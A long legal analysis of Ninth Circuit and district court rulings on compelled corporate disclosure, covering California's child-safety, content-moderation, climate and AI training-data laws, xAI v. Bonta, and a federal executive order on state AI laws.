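California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act applied to online services that children were likely to use. Before offering a new feature, a company had to write an assessment of how the feature might harm children, including whether it could expose them to harmful content. The company then had to draw up a plan, with a timeline, to reduce the risks. The attorney general could ask for the assessment but had to keep it confidential.

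In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court held that the assessment requirement compelled speech because a company had to "opine on" possible harm to children. It classed these opinions as noncommercial, applied strict scrutiny, and upheld an injunction against the assessments. It reasoned that California could instead have encouraged companies to offer content filters, taught parents and children about the risks, or enforced existing criminal laws. The court also objected that the state was using companies as censors, because a company that identified some content as harmful then had to plan how to keep children away from it. Since that objection depends on both the assessment and the plan, it would be weaker against a law that only required a company to describe a risk.

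The court decided the second case, *X Corp. v. Bonta*, about three weeks later. AB 587 required large social media companies to send the attorney general two reports a year for publication. Each company had to state whether its terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. It also had to provide any definitions, explain how it enforced its rules, and report how many posts it had flagged and acted on.

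The trial judge had treated these reports as factual accounts of a company's own policies and had refused to block the reporting requirement. The Ninth Circuit reversed. It reasoned that the reports were not commercial speech, because they went beyond the terms of the service and required a company to reveal its opinions on how to define and handle politically disputed categories. Applying strict scrutiny, the court found that California could have required less, for example by making companies disclose which categories they moderated without defining them, or publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals.

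Both alternatives also require disclosure, so the judges objected to making a company explain itself in terms the state had chosen, not to all compelled transparency about moderation. California settled with X in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the disputed provisions.

### Labels on AI-made election videos

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. Two months later California passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive election content. The law allowed parody only if it was labeled as manipulated for satire or parody. In a video, the label had to be at least as large as any other text on the screen.

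John Mendez, a federal trial judge in Sacramento, blocked almost all of AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* that October. He reasoned that parody is not commercial speech and that the required label made parodists add an unwanted message that weakened the joke. The label would also have filled the screen in Kohls's video, and Mendez thought the requirement was too burdensome even under the easier test for commercial disclosures. He left in place, for the time being, a requirement for spoken disclosures in audio recordings, which suggests that the label's size mattered a good deal. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violates the First Amendment.

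A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to label or remove some election content. Mendez struck it down under Section 230, the liability shield for websites, so that ruling does not help show when a label violates the First Amendment. A trial judge's rulings also do not bind other judges.

### California's climate disclosure laws

The most important ruling concerns two climate disclosure laws that Newsom signed on October 7, 2023. Senator Wiener wrote SB 253, and Senator Henry Stern wrote SB 261. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports the court's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675.

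SB 253 requires companies that do business in California and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions each year in three categories. For a large bakery, Scope 1 would include emissions from the gas it burns in its ovens. Scope 2 would cover emissions from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 would cover emissions elsewhere in its supply chain, such as those of the farms that grow its wheat and the trucking companies that deliver its bread. Scope 1 and 2 reports were due in November 2026, and Scope 3 reports were to begin in 2027.

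SB 261 has a lower revenue threshold, $500 million. It would require the bakery to publish a different kind of report every two years, explaining how climate change might damage its finances and what it was doing in response. The report would have to cover physical dangers, such as failed harvests, and the effects of a shift away from fossil fuels, such as a new carbon tax. It would also have to follow an existing international framework for financial disclosures.

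The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued in 2024, arguing that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act, and burdened interstate commerce. The trial judge, Otis Wright, dismissed the claims that federal law displaced the state's laws and that California was regulating conduct beyond its borders. FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting* explains that he then refused a preliminary injunction on the speech claim. He considered the emissions figures "purely factual and uncontroversial" and thought SB 261's more narrative reports would probably survive intermediate scrutiny.

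On appeal, the challengers argued in their opening brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Randolph*, that neither law regulated commercial speech, that *Zauderer* did not apply, and that both laws would fail any level of scrutiny. The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice supported the state in its *Brief of Amicus Curiae*, arguing that the laws did not force companies to give an opinion on climate change and that they passed both the *Zauderer* and *Central Hudson* tests.

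On November 18, 2025, the Ninth Circuit suspended SB 261 during the appeal but left SB 253 in force, in the one-page order *United States of America Chamber of Commerce v. Randolph* (Ninth Circuit, 2025). The court gave no reasons, but the order hinted at the answer it explained a year later. The Chamber had already asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and its lawyer withdrew that request the same day in the letter *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Sanchez* (Scalia, 2025). At the argument in January 2026, the judges repeatedly asked how closely the disclosures were "tethered" to commercial transactions, according to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights*.

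### Emissions from a company's own operations

On November 9, 2026, the court decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the opinion, and Judge Kiyo Matsumoto, a trial judge visiting from Brooklyn, joined her. They divided the speech covered by the two laws into three kinds.

The Ninth Circuit majority held that Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports are commercial speech. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority reasoned that the reports contain facts about the company's own operations and "bear on capital transactions", meaning that investors may use them. It compared the figures to product warnings, because high emissions may signal lower returns. It also stressed that no company had to "attribute culpability, assign moral significance to its emissions", or endorse California's climate policy.

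That comparison widens the category of commercial speech. An emissions report doesn't offer anything for sale, and its most likely users are buying the company's shares rather than its products. The majority evidently did not think commercial speech had to be part of an advertisement or a sale to a customer.

The judges then applied intermediate scrutiny. They did not decide whether the easier *Zauderer* test applied, because the reporting rule passed anyway. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court accepted two of California's three stated interests: giving investors accurate information that companies already have, and reducing emissions. The state could support the second with studies that found emissions fell by roughly 7 to 8 percent when governments required this kind of reporting.

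The third interest was preventing misleading speech. California complained that some companies presented themselves as environmentally responsible while lobbying against climate legislation. The court found no evidence that companies that talked about climate change routinely misled anyone, and it did not consider this combination inherently misleading. These findings would have seriously weakened the state's case in a circuit that confined *Zauderer* to correcting deception, but California needed only one of its other interests.

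The challengers also argued that California should have limited the law to publicly traded companies or estimated the emissions itself. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and rejected both arguments.

### Emissions from suppliers and customers

The majority reached the opposite conclusion on Scope 3 emissions, which come from sources that the reporting company neither owns nor controls. For that reason, it found the reports "insufficiently tethered to the reporting entity’s own operations and capital transactions" to count as commercial speech, as quoted by WilmerHale, and applied strict scrutiny.

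Much of the court's analysis concerned whether companies could report Scope 3 emissions accurately. A bakery, for example, would have to ask a wheat farmer how much fuel he burns or estimate the amount from industry averages. According to Morrison Foerster, the court did not think either method was accurate enough to justify compelling the reports when California could rely on voluntary reporting or produce its own estimates. The judges also thought that emissions so far removed from a company affected its risks too remotely to matter much to investors. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

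The choice of test made a large difference. The possibility that California could estimate emissions itself helped defeat the rule for Scope 3 but not for Scopes 1 and 2. Still, the state might have lost on Scope 3 under intermediate scrutiny too, because its evidence was so weak.

### Reports on climate risk

All three judges agreed that SB 261 was likely unconstitutional, according to the Reuters report *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). The majority, as quoted by WilmerHale, classed the risk reports as noncommercial speech because they required "subjective ideological assessments". The court thought that a company in practice had to "answer a speculative and contested policy question".

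The court objected that a company would have to predict uncertain events, including future legislation, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and judge how climate change should influence its business model and strategy. It contrasted these requirements with reporting past emissions. It also objected that California had prescribed the framework companies had to use to express these judgments.

The majority relied on the combination of prediction, value judgment and political controversy, and it did not hold that a state may never require a forecast. An objection to prediction alone would also apply to other rules that require companies to make predictions, such as the federal securities rules that require public companies to describe the main risks facing their business.

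SB 261 failed strict scrutiny for much the same reasons as Scope 3. California could have offered companies incentives to disclose climate risks voluntarily, or regulated emissions directly if it wanted to lower them. It had not shown that risk reports would reduce emissions. According to Stempel, the court also suggested that the state could circulate disclosures that companies already make.

### The partial dissent and further appeals

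Judge Bennett, who had joined the rulings for NetChoice and X two years earlier, would have blocked both climate laws in full. According to WilmerHale, he concurred in the judgment in part, meaning he agreed with some of the outcome but did not join the majority's reasoning. The three-part classification therefore had only two votes, but it still binds later panels.

The ruling leaves SB 253's requirement to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions at some risk too. The court sent the case back to Wright to decide whether the Scope 3 rule is severable, meaning that the rest of the law can operate without it. If he finds that it isn't, he could also suspend the Scope 1 and 2 reports, although companies have just filed the first ones. The parties can present more evidence before he makes a final ruling, and the Chamber has said it will seek permanent injunctions.

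Either side could ask a larger panel to rehear the appeal. WilmerHale put the usual deadline at about November 23. The list of filings in the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* ends with the November 9 decision, and The Dispute Index still described rehearing as possible in its November 23 update. Neither records a petition for rehearing. A party normally has 90 days from the ruling or from a denial of rehearing to ask the Supreme Court for review, so that request could come in February 2027 or later.

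### The line between facts and judgments

Together, the rulings let a state require a company to report facts about its own products or operations if those facts matter to a buyer or investor. But they make it very hard for a state to demand the company's judgment on a disputed question, such as what harms children or how climate change should alter a business.

| Requirement | Speech and test | Result |
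|---|---|---|
| Phone-radiation notice (2019) | Commercial; *Zauderer* | Upheld |
| Acrylamide warning (2022) | Commercial; failed *Zauderer* | Blocked |
| Glyphosate warning (2023) | Commercial; *Central Hudson* | Blocked |
| Assessments of risks to children (2024) | Noncommercial; strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Content-moderation reports (2024) | Noncommercial; strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Labels on parody videos (2024, trial court) | Noncommercial; strict scrutiny | Blocked |
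| Scope 1 and 2 emissions (2026) | Commercial; intermediate scrutiny | Allowed |
| Scope 3 emissions (2026) | Noncommercial; strict scrutiny | Blocked |
| Climate-risk reports (2026) | Noncommercial; strict scrutiny | Blocked |

Every requirement that courts reviewed under strict scrutiny failed, so the most important argument in these cases was usually about how to classify the speech. A politically charged subject was not enough to trigger strict scrutiny. California may still require companies to publish emissions figures, even though climate change is at least as divisive as phone safety. This supports the reading of *NIFLA* in the Berkeley case, under which the court looks at what the company is required to say about the subject.

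For Scope 3, the majority relied on whose emissions a company must report, rather than on a division between fact and opinion. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a farmer's tractor is as much a fact as a tonne from the bakery's oven, though harder for the bakery to measure. A required disclosure can therefore lose its status as commercial speech either because it calls for a judgment or because it concerns someone else's conduct.

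*X Corp.* is harder to reconcile with *Sanchez*. The number of posts a company removed for harassment is a fact about its own operations, and some users and advertisers would want to know it. The best explanation is probably that companies can measure emissions in an agreed unit but must take a position on what misinformation is before they can count it. That explanation works less well for the part of AB 587 that only required a company to state whether its terms of service defined a category, which anyone could check by reading them.

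The phone and glyphosate rulings are in tension too. Berkeley's notice accurately described federal guidelines, and the court upheld it because its sentences were true. California's last glyphosate warning also accurately described what two agencies had concluded, but the court rejected it. The scientific disagreement over glyphosate explains part of the difference. But in the chemical cases the judges also asked what an ordinary person would conclude from the warning, as Friedland did in her dissent.

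The level of scrutiny also varies. If California required the bakery to put a cancer warning for acrylamide on its bread, the warning would concern a disputed risk, but it would be commercial speech because it came with a product, and the state would have to satisfy *Central Hudson* at most. The bakery's climate risk report would also concern a disputed risk, but the state would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. A state must therefore meet a stricter test to make companies discuss a danger in detail than to require a short label, even though companies can choose their own words in the longer document.

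Confidentiality has not protected laws that require companies to give opinions, either. In *NetChoice*, companies had to give their assessments to the attorney general only on request, and the court still applied strict scrutiny. A small audience may reduce the harm to a company that dislikes what it has to write, but the law still compels the company to write it.

A ruling on an Oregon law shows that the First Amendment can allow a state to make a company explain its own decisions. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report information about their prices, including the reasons for large increases. A trial judge had ruled for the industry, but in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025) the Ninth Circuit reversed, with Judge Carlos Bea dissenting in part. Explaining a price increase involves some judgment about which causes mattered, but the company is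 explaining something it has already done with its own product. SB 261, by contrast, would have made companies predict how legislatures, courts and the public would respond to climate change.

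## xAI v. Bonta: the challenge to training-data disclosure

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop California from enforcing AB 2013, a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case proceeds. The Oregon drug-pricing ruling was a central precedent at that stage. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18. The court had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), and the law is still in force.

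xAI has since become SpaceXAI, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, but the court papers keep the old name.

### What AB 2013 requires and what xAI posted

The law covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system that Californians can use, whether or not they pay for it. It applies to systems released since January 1, 2022. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for company size. It also has no general exemption for open-weight models, so a small firm that fine-tunes and publishes a model may have to comply.

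Before releasing a system or a substantial update, the developer must post on its website a "high-level summary" of its datasets. The summary must cover twelve topics, but the statute does not limit it to them.

| Subject | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Where the data came from | Sources or owners; whether the developer bought or licensed the data; when it collected the data |
| What the data contains | Number of data points; types of data points; whether there is material under copyright, trademark or patent; whether there is personal information; whether there is aggregate consumer information |
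| What the developer did with it | When it first used the data; whether it used synthetic data; any cleaning or processing, and why; how the data serves the system's intended purpose |

Most of these topics call for a date, a rough number, or a yes or no. The last two also require the developer to say what it was trying to achieve, which makes them the easiest to attack as demands for opinion.

AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security and integrity or solely to operate aircraft, as well as national security or defense systems available only to a federal entity. It has no penalty clause. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), written shortly after the suit began, Sokhansanj expected the attorney general to enforce the law through the state's Unfair Competition Law. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested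 money for enforcement.

xAI published a disclosure on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued. It described this in a footnote to its later motion as a precaution, and said the text was general enough to reveal no trade secrets. The document is called *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, after the safety document SB 53 requires, which suggests that xAI used it for both laws. According to Popular AI, it names broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material. OpenAI's disclosure is similarly general, though it adds that the company began collecting data around 2018.

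xAI has therefore not refused to publish anything. It wants to stop California from demanding more than it has already posted, and nobody yet knows whether California will.

### The complaint

xAI filed its complaint against Attorney General Rob Bonta in the federal court for the Central District of California, three days before the law took effect. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company set out its arguments more fully on January 16, in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

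The motion's longest argument concerns property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Supreme Court recognized in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. xAI claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in how it cleans them. It gave the example of training a legal model. Most developers would think of using the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source might get a better model, and a rival that learned of the source could copy the idea.

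xAI argued that disclosure would be an outright appropriation, because a trade secret is worthless once everyone knows it. Alternatively, it argued that the law fails the balancing test for regulations that go too far, under which a court considers the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. xAI had started building models in early 2023, before anyone introduced AB 2013. Sokhansanj agreed that applying the law to older models could help this claim, but thought that OpenAI's and Anthropic's general disclosures would hurt it, because they suggest that a company can comply without giving away anything valuable.

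The First Amendment argument takes up less than four pages. xAI argued that the right not to speak covers facts as well as opinions, and that a law dictating the subjects of a company's speech is content-based and must pass strict scrutiny. Besides *NIFLA* and *X Corp.*, it cited *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring professional fundraisers to tell potential donors how much of the money they collected went to charity.

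xAI argued that the law would fail even under intermediate scrutiny because it doesn't help consumers. According to xAI, people want to know how well a model works, and the company already publishes "model cards" reporting its own tests, including tests for political bias. xAI also objected that the law covers models from 2022 that hardly anyone still uses.

xAI added that the exemptions discriminate by viewpoint. In its account, California had decided that training data for security, aviation and military systems was important enough to keep secret, while data for a creative-writing model was not. This is the weakest part of the complaint. A system that helps fly an aircraft and a system that writes poems do not express opposing views, and Sokhansanj also doubted that exemptions based on a system's purpose amount to viewpoint discrimination.

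xAI had slightly better evidence in the bill's history. An analysis for the California Senate said that the disclosures would help people identify and mitigate biases, and it contained a complaint about "data riddled with implicit and explicit biases". xAI argued that California was trying to change models' output by exposing their training data. But the statute doesn't require developers to say whether a dataset is biased, and readers can use the summary equally well whether they think a model leans too far left or too far right.

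Finally, xAI called the law unconstitutionally vague. It said it could not tell whether a "high-level" summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. It also asked whether a developer could name "the Internet" as a source or had to mention, for example, the Library of Congress, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

### Bernal's reasoning on speech

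Bernal heard argument on February 23 and ruled on March 4. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue, partly because Bonta had not disavowed enforcement, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. Law360's *X.AI LLC v. Rob Bonta* records that the day before the ruling, xAI was still complaining that the state had not properly told the court whether it planned to enforce the law.

AB 2013, like other disclosure mandates, is content-based because it tells a company what to write about. California therefore needed the exception for commercial speech to apply, and most of Bernal's First Amendment analysis is about whether it did.

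Judge Bernal decided that the required disclosure very likely counted as commercial speech. He relied on Ninth Circuit rulings that treat a required disclosure as commercial speech if it informs people about an actual or potential sale, even if it doesn't propose one. He described AI models as competing products and thought the training-data summaries would help people decide which models to use and whether to rely on the results. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reproduces the central passages of his opinion.

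Bernal noted that the phrase about data "riddled" with biases came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, and that no legislator had said it. He found nothing in the statute to suggest that California was trying to influence Grok's answers. He wrote that a person might want to know whether a model had learned from medical or scientific data, and that there is nothing political about that. Some people might use the summaries to avoid models they considered politically biased, but he thought customers were entitled to do so.

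This answers xAI's best quotation, but not the milder statement that the disclosures would help people identify biases. California could probably defend that statement too, because *X Corp.* concerned companies that had to explain their own views on disputed categories, and AB 2013 does not require such an explanation.

Bernal then considered which commercial-speech test to use. He said he might be inclined to find the required information factual, noncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. He chose *Central Hudson* anyway, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising, and AB 2013 is further from advertising than those cases were. He attributed the argument for *Zauderer* to xAI, apparently by mistake. xAI had asked for strict scrutiny in its motion and had not cited *Zauderer*, whose lenient test would favor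 the state.

His choice is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley phone case, in which the Ninth Circuit held that *Zauderer* also covers disclosures that aren't meant to correct deception. He would have had a stronger reason for it if he had doubted that the summaries were factual, but he seemed to think they were.

### A "distinct possibility" of winning

Under *Central Hudson*, California had to show that AB 2013 directly advances a substantial interest without going further than necessary. Bernal said it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful about a model from a summary of its data, but he did not find that California had proved its case. Evidence might later show that the summaries have little value for important decisions, or that the law requires more disclosure than is needed for transparency. He also warned that "consumer curiosity" is generally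 not a substantial interest by itself. He left open whether California might be able to show that it had a purpose beyond transparency itself.

The judge denied xAI's motion for a preliminary injunction, which requires a likelihood of success, because he concluded that xAI had shown only a "distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*.

This part of the ruling is the most open to challenge. Bernal said that the state had to justify the law, found it unclear whether it could, and then resolved that uncertainty against xAI. The Supreme Court said in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that burdens of proof at this stage follow the burdens at trial, which suggests that California should have had to show it was likely to succeed in justifying AB 2013. The Ninth Circuit could correct this mistake and still rule for the state, either by applying *Zauderer* or by finding the existing evidence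 sufficient.

### Trade secrets and vagueness

Bernal accepted that dataset details could in theory be trade secrets. But he faulted xAI for "generalized, abstract pleading", according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes a similar complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI could not easily name its secrets in a public filing, but it could have asked to file the details under seal. In its motion, xAI mentioned courts that had issued protective orders for AI training data.

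Bernal was also unpersuaded by the vagueness claim, because the statute follows the phrase "high-level summary" with a precise list of topics, and xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty. xAI had also asked whether the law would make it describe systems it licensed from others, but it hadn't claimed to license any. Bernal left for later whether a summary must cover all the data used in "development" or only the data used in "training". The statute uses both words, and xAI says "development" covers far more data.

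### How much a summary reveals

Each side has trouble keeping its arguments consistent. California says a company can comply in general terms without revealing a secret, but also that the summaries help people choose between products. Making the summaries more general strengthens the first argument but weakens the second.

Suppose the developer of a legal chatbot writes that it used "publicly available legal documents" for training. Neither its rivals nor a lawyer deciding whether to buy the chatbot learns anything from this. If the developer instead writes that it licensed 200,000 tax briefs from a named archive, all filed before 2022, the lawyer learns that the chatbot may be good on tax and out of date, and competitors learn where to buy the briefs.

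xAI has the opposite problem, because it argues that the same facts are extremely valuable to competitors and almost meaningless to customers. This is possible if only engineers can interpret them. But many customers are businesses with engineers of their own, and journalists and researchers can explain a summary to everyone else.

The dilemma doesn't apply to some of the twelve topics. Many users care whether a dataset contains personal information, for example, and a rival would learn very little from a "yes." A court that looked at each topic separately might uphold that requirement but doubt the one about sources. Bernal considered the list as a whole, probably because xAI had attacked it that way.

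### What xAI and California argued on appeal

xAI's opening brief, filed in May, called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law* (Moreno, 2026). The company argued that curiosity was the only interest California had asserted before Bernal, and that he had denied the injunction on speculation that the state might someday prove more, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026).

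xAI also renewed its demand for strict scrutiny. It had explained its theory at greater length two months earlier in *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), where it urged the Supreme Court to review the Oregon ruling. xAI argued that commercial speech is speech that does no more than propose a transaction. On this view, the state may sometimes make a company add a fact to its advertising, but a company that says nothing about its training data has produced no commercial speech to regulate, so an order to publish is simply compelled speech.

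In the same brief, xAI called the Ninth Circuit's broader definition circular. xAI argued that any fact about a product might affect somebody's decision to buy it, so any fact would count as commercial speech. Under that definition, disclosing the fact would inform buyers, so the state's interest in informing buyers would always be satisfied. xAI wrote that consumers would love to know how Hermès decides who may buy a Birkin bag, or how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work.

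The circularity objection is serious, and Bernal's warning about curiosity shows that he saw it too. But xAI's remedy is much broader than the problem. A court could instead require evidence that a disclosure helps people make an actual decision, which would probably rule out the Birkin bag example. Under xAI's definition, a state that wanted an ingredient list on food sold without advertising would need some other exception to strict scrutiny. xAI acknowledges that such an exception may exist for long-established health and safety warnings.

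California answered in July that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The state asked for a test less demanding than strict scrutiny and claimed "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. It said the information helps people compare systems and judge where a system's biases or limitations might come from. This purpose is fairly close to the one xAI had called discriminatory, but California said it would help users of any political view.

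In its September reply, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect.

### The outside briefs

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed the most detailed outside brief for California, joined by 28 scholars and civil-society groups. One of them, the Open Markets Institute (2026), described the case as one of the first federal appellate tests of whether states may require transparency from companies that build powerful AI systems. No outside group seems to have supported xAI as prominently.

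The nonprofit compared AB 2013 to an ingredient label and asked the court to apply *Zauderer*, as it had in the Berkeley case. It made several specific replies to xAI:

- xAI had quoted a Supreme Court opinion as if it defined commercial speech, but the full sentence says only how courts "usually" define it.
- xAI distinguished the Oregon law because drug companies report to a state agency, while AB 2013 requires publication. But Oregon's agency then publishes the reports, except for trade secrets.
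- xAI objected that it had no economic reason to publish the summaries. Tobacco sellers have no economic reason to mention health risks either, and courts still treat their warnings as commercial speech.
- xAI objected to explaining the purpose of its data and its cleaning, but nobody disputes why developers clean data.

The last reply is persuasive for an answer such as "we removed duplicates". It would be less persuasive if a company had filtered out text it considered hateful or false, because explaining that choice might reveal the kind of opinion that *X Corp.* protects. AB 2013 probably lets the company answer in general terms, which would reduce the problem.

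The nonprofit also noted that xAI's lawyer had compared training data to ingredients while arguing about trade secrets at the hearing before Bernal. The comparison is imperfect for California because AB 2013 requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of the data, while a cereal box lists wheat but usually doesn't name the farm.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually defends speakers against the government, also supported California. It argued that laws promoting accurate information about commercial products deserve relaxed review, and that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Its support makes it harder for xAI to present the case as a conflict between free speech and regulation. But the Institute also wrote that transparency helps people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens".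 California may prefer to stress the benefit to consumers, because the more a disclosure serves public debate, the less it looks like commercial speech.

### The argument on November 18

According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer at the hearing where the state's power to demand information ends. That question was also xAI's main concern in its Supreme Court brief. AB 2013 makes it harder to avoid because the law's list of topics is open-ended.

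The judges must follow *Sanchez*, the climate ruling another panel had issued nine days earlier, which partly supports California. Most of AB 2013 requires the kind of disclosure that ruling allowed, because developers are describing data they collected, bought and used rather than making predictions or reporting on other businesses. xAI could reply that investors use emissions figures and that California has not shown that anyone uses training-data summaries.

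### What a narrow or a broad ruling would change

The Ninth Circuit is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it rules. The judges could say little about the First Amendment, for example by agreeing that xAI's evidence was insufficient, or they could settle which test applies to AI disclosure laws in nine western states.

| Possible ruling | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on other AI disclosure laws |
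|---|---|---|
| xAI has not yet proved enough | Stays in force for now | Small |
| *Zauderer* applies | Very likely survives | States can defend factual disclosures fairly easily |
| *Central Hudson* applies | Depends on the evidence | States need proof that each disclosure is useful |
| The law takes trade secrets or is too vague | Probably blocked, at least for xAI | Limited, since other laws have different wording and protections |
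| Strict scrutiny applies | Very likely blocked | Most would be in danger |

A win for xAI on trade secrets would have less effect on SB 53, which, unlike AB 2013, lets companies redact trade secrets from what they publish. A ruling on vagueness would depend largely on AB 2013's wording.

Strict scrutiny would be far more damaging. AB 2013 mostly requires companies to disclose facts about a product, so if it were subject to strict scrutiny, a law requiring companies to assess and explain catastrophic risk would be very unlikely to face an easier test. Ben Rashkovich, senior counsel at Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, told Transformer that xAI's position could plausibly rule out all government disclosure requirements for AI. Disclosure rules in other industries could also be at risk.

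Even if California won under *Central Hudson*, companies could still dispute the usefulness of each new disclosure. Rashkovich worries that repeated requests for injunctions would leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably". AI changes within months, so a year's delay might make a disclosure useless.

Rashkovich still expects the courts to lean toward California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief, put xAI's chance of winning at "probably pretty low". Their confidence is reasonable because the Ninth Circuit has a broad view of commercial speech, Bernal ruled for the state even under the stricter of the two commercial-speech tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic have complied without visible harm. MacKenzie thinks the case is worth fighting because a loss for California could prevent Congress, as well as the states, from passing transparency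 laws.

The Supreme Court could also change the outcome. In their petition in the Oregon case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug companies ask whether a state can satisfy intermediate scrutiny merely by aiming to correct "information asymmetries" about a product, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026). On June 22 the justices asked for the federal government's views. They do this for only about a dozen of the thousands of petitions they receive in a term, according to Morgan's *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge* (2026). If they took the case and narrowed the definition of commercial speech, California would have to defend AB 2013 again without the ruling Bernal relied on. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology anticipated this and wrote that its argument also rests on two older Ninth Circuit rulings, the Berkeley case and *American Beverage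 Association v. San Francisco* (2019), but the Supreme Court could narrow those too.

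## Federal action against state AI laws and the Colorado case

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws. One clause suggests that a state may violate the First Amendment by making AI developers disclose information. xAI raised the same objection against California later that month. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI in a second lawsuit, against Colorado, but the department's own claim was about equal protection.

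### Where the order mentions the First Amendment

In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump complains that companies face 50 different sets of rules, that some states make them "embed ideological bias within models", and that some regulate business beyond their borders. His example of such bias is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he says may force models to produce false results.

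The First Amendment appears only once, in an instruction to the Commerce Department to review existing state laws. The review had to identify, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force AI developers, or businesses that use AI, to publish or hand over information in ways that violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

Read literally, the order's constitutional language applies only to disclosure. Trump didn't explain in the order why making a model change its answers would be unconstitutional. The obvious theory is compelled speech, but a government lawyer would then have to argue that a model's answers are protected speech. Courts haven't settled that question, and a federal agency that won on it could find it harder to regulate chatbots itself.

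The word "truthful" is also hard to apply to forecasts. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan, and the model gives low scores to people from certain neighborhoods. If a state requires the bank to adjust the scores because they disproportionately affect one racial group, the new scores might predict repayment slightly less well. The administration would call that falsifying the output. But a forecast based on decades of discriminatory lending may have been wrong to begin with.

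SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't dictate a model's answers, so only the disclosure clause could apply to them. The order names neither law. A draft leaked in November 2025 criticized both SB 53 and Colorado's law, but the version Trump signed mentions only Colorado's. The omission was a limited concession, because Commerce could still have listed SB 53 as a law that compels developers to report.

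Trump also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state rules. A federal requirement to publish compels speech just as much as a state one, so the proposal makes sense only if the administration thinks some disclosure rules for AI developers are constitutional.

### Why state laws stay in force

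A president can't repeal a state statute, and an executive order by itself only directs the executive branch. Federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with the Constitution, an act of Congress, or a binding rule that an agency issued under authority from Congress. The law firm ZwillGen explained in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a week after the order was signed, that state AI laws therefore remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

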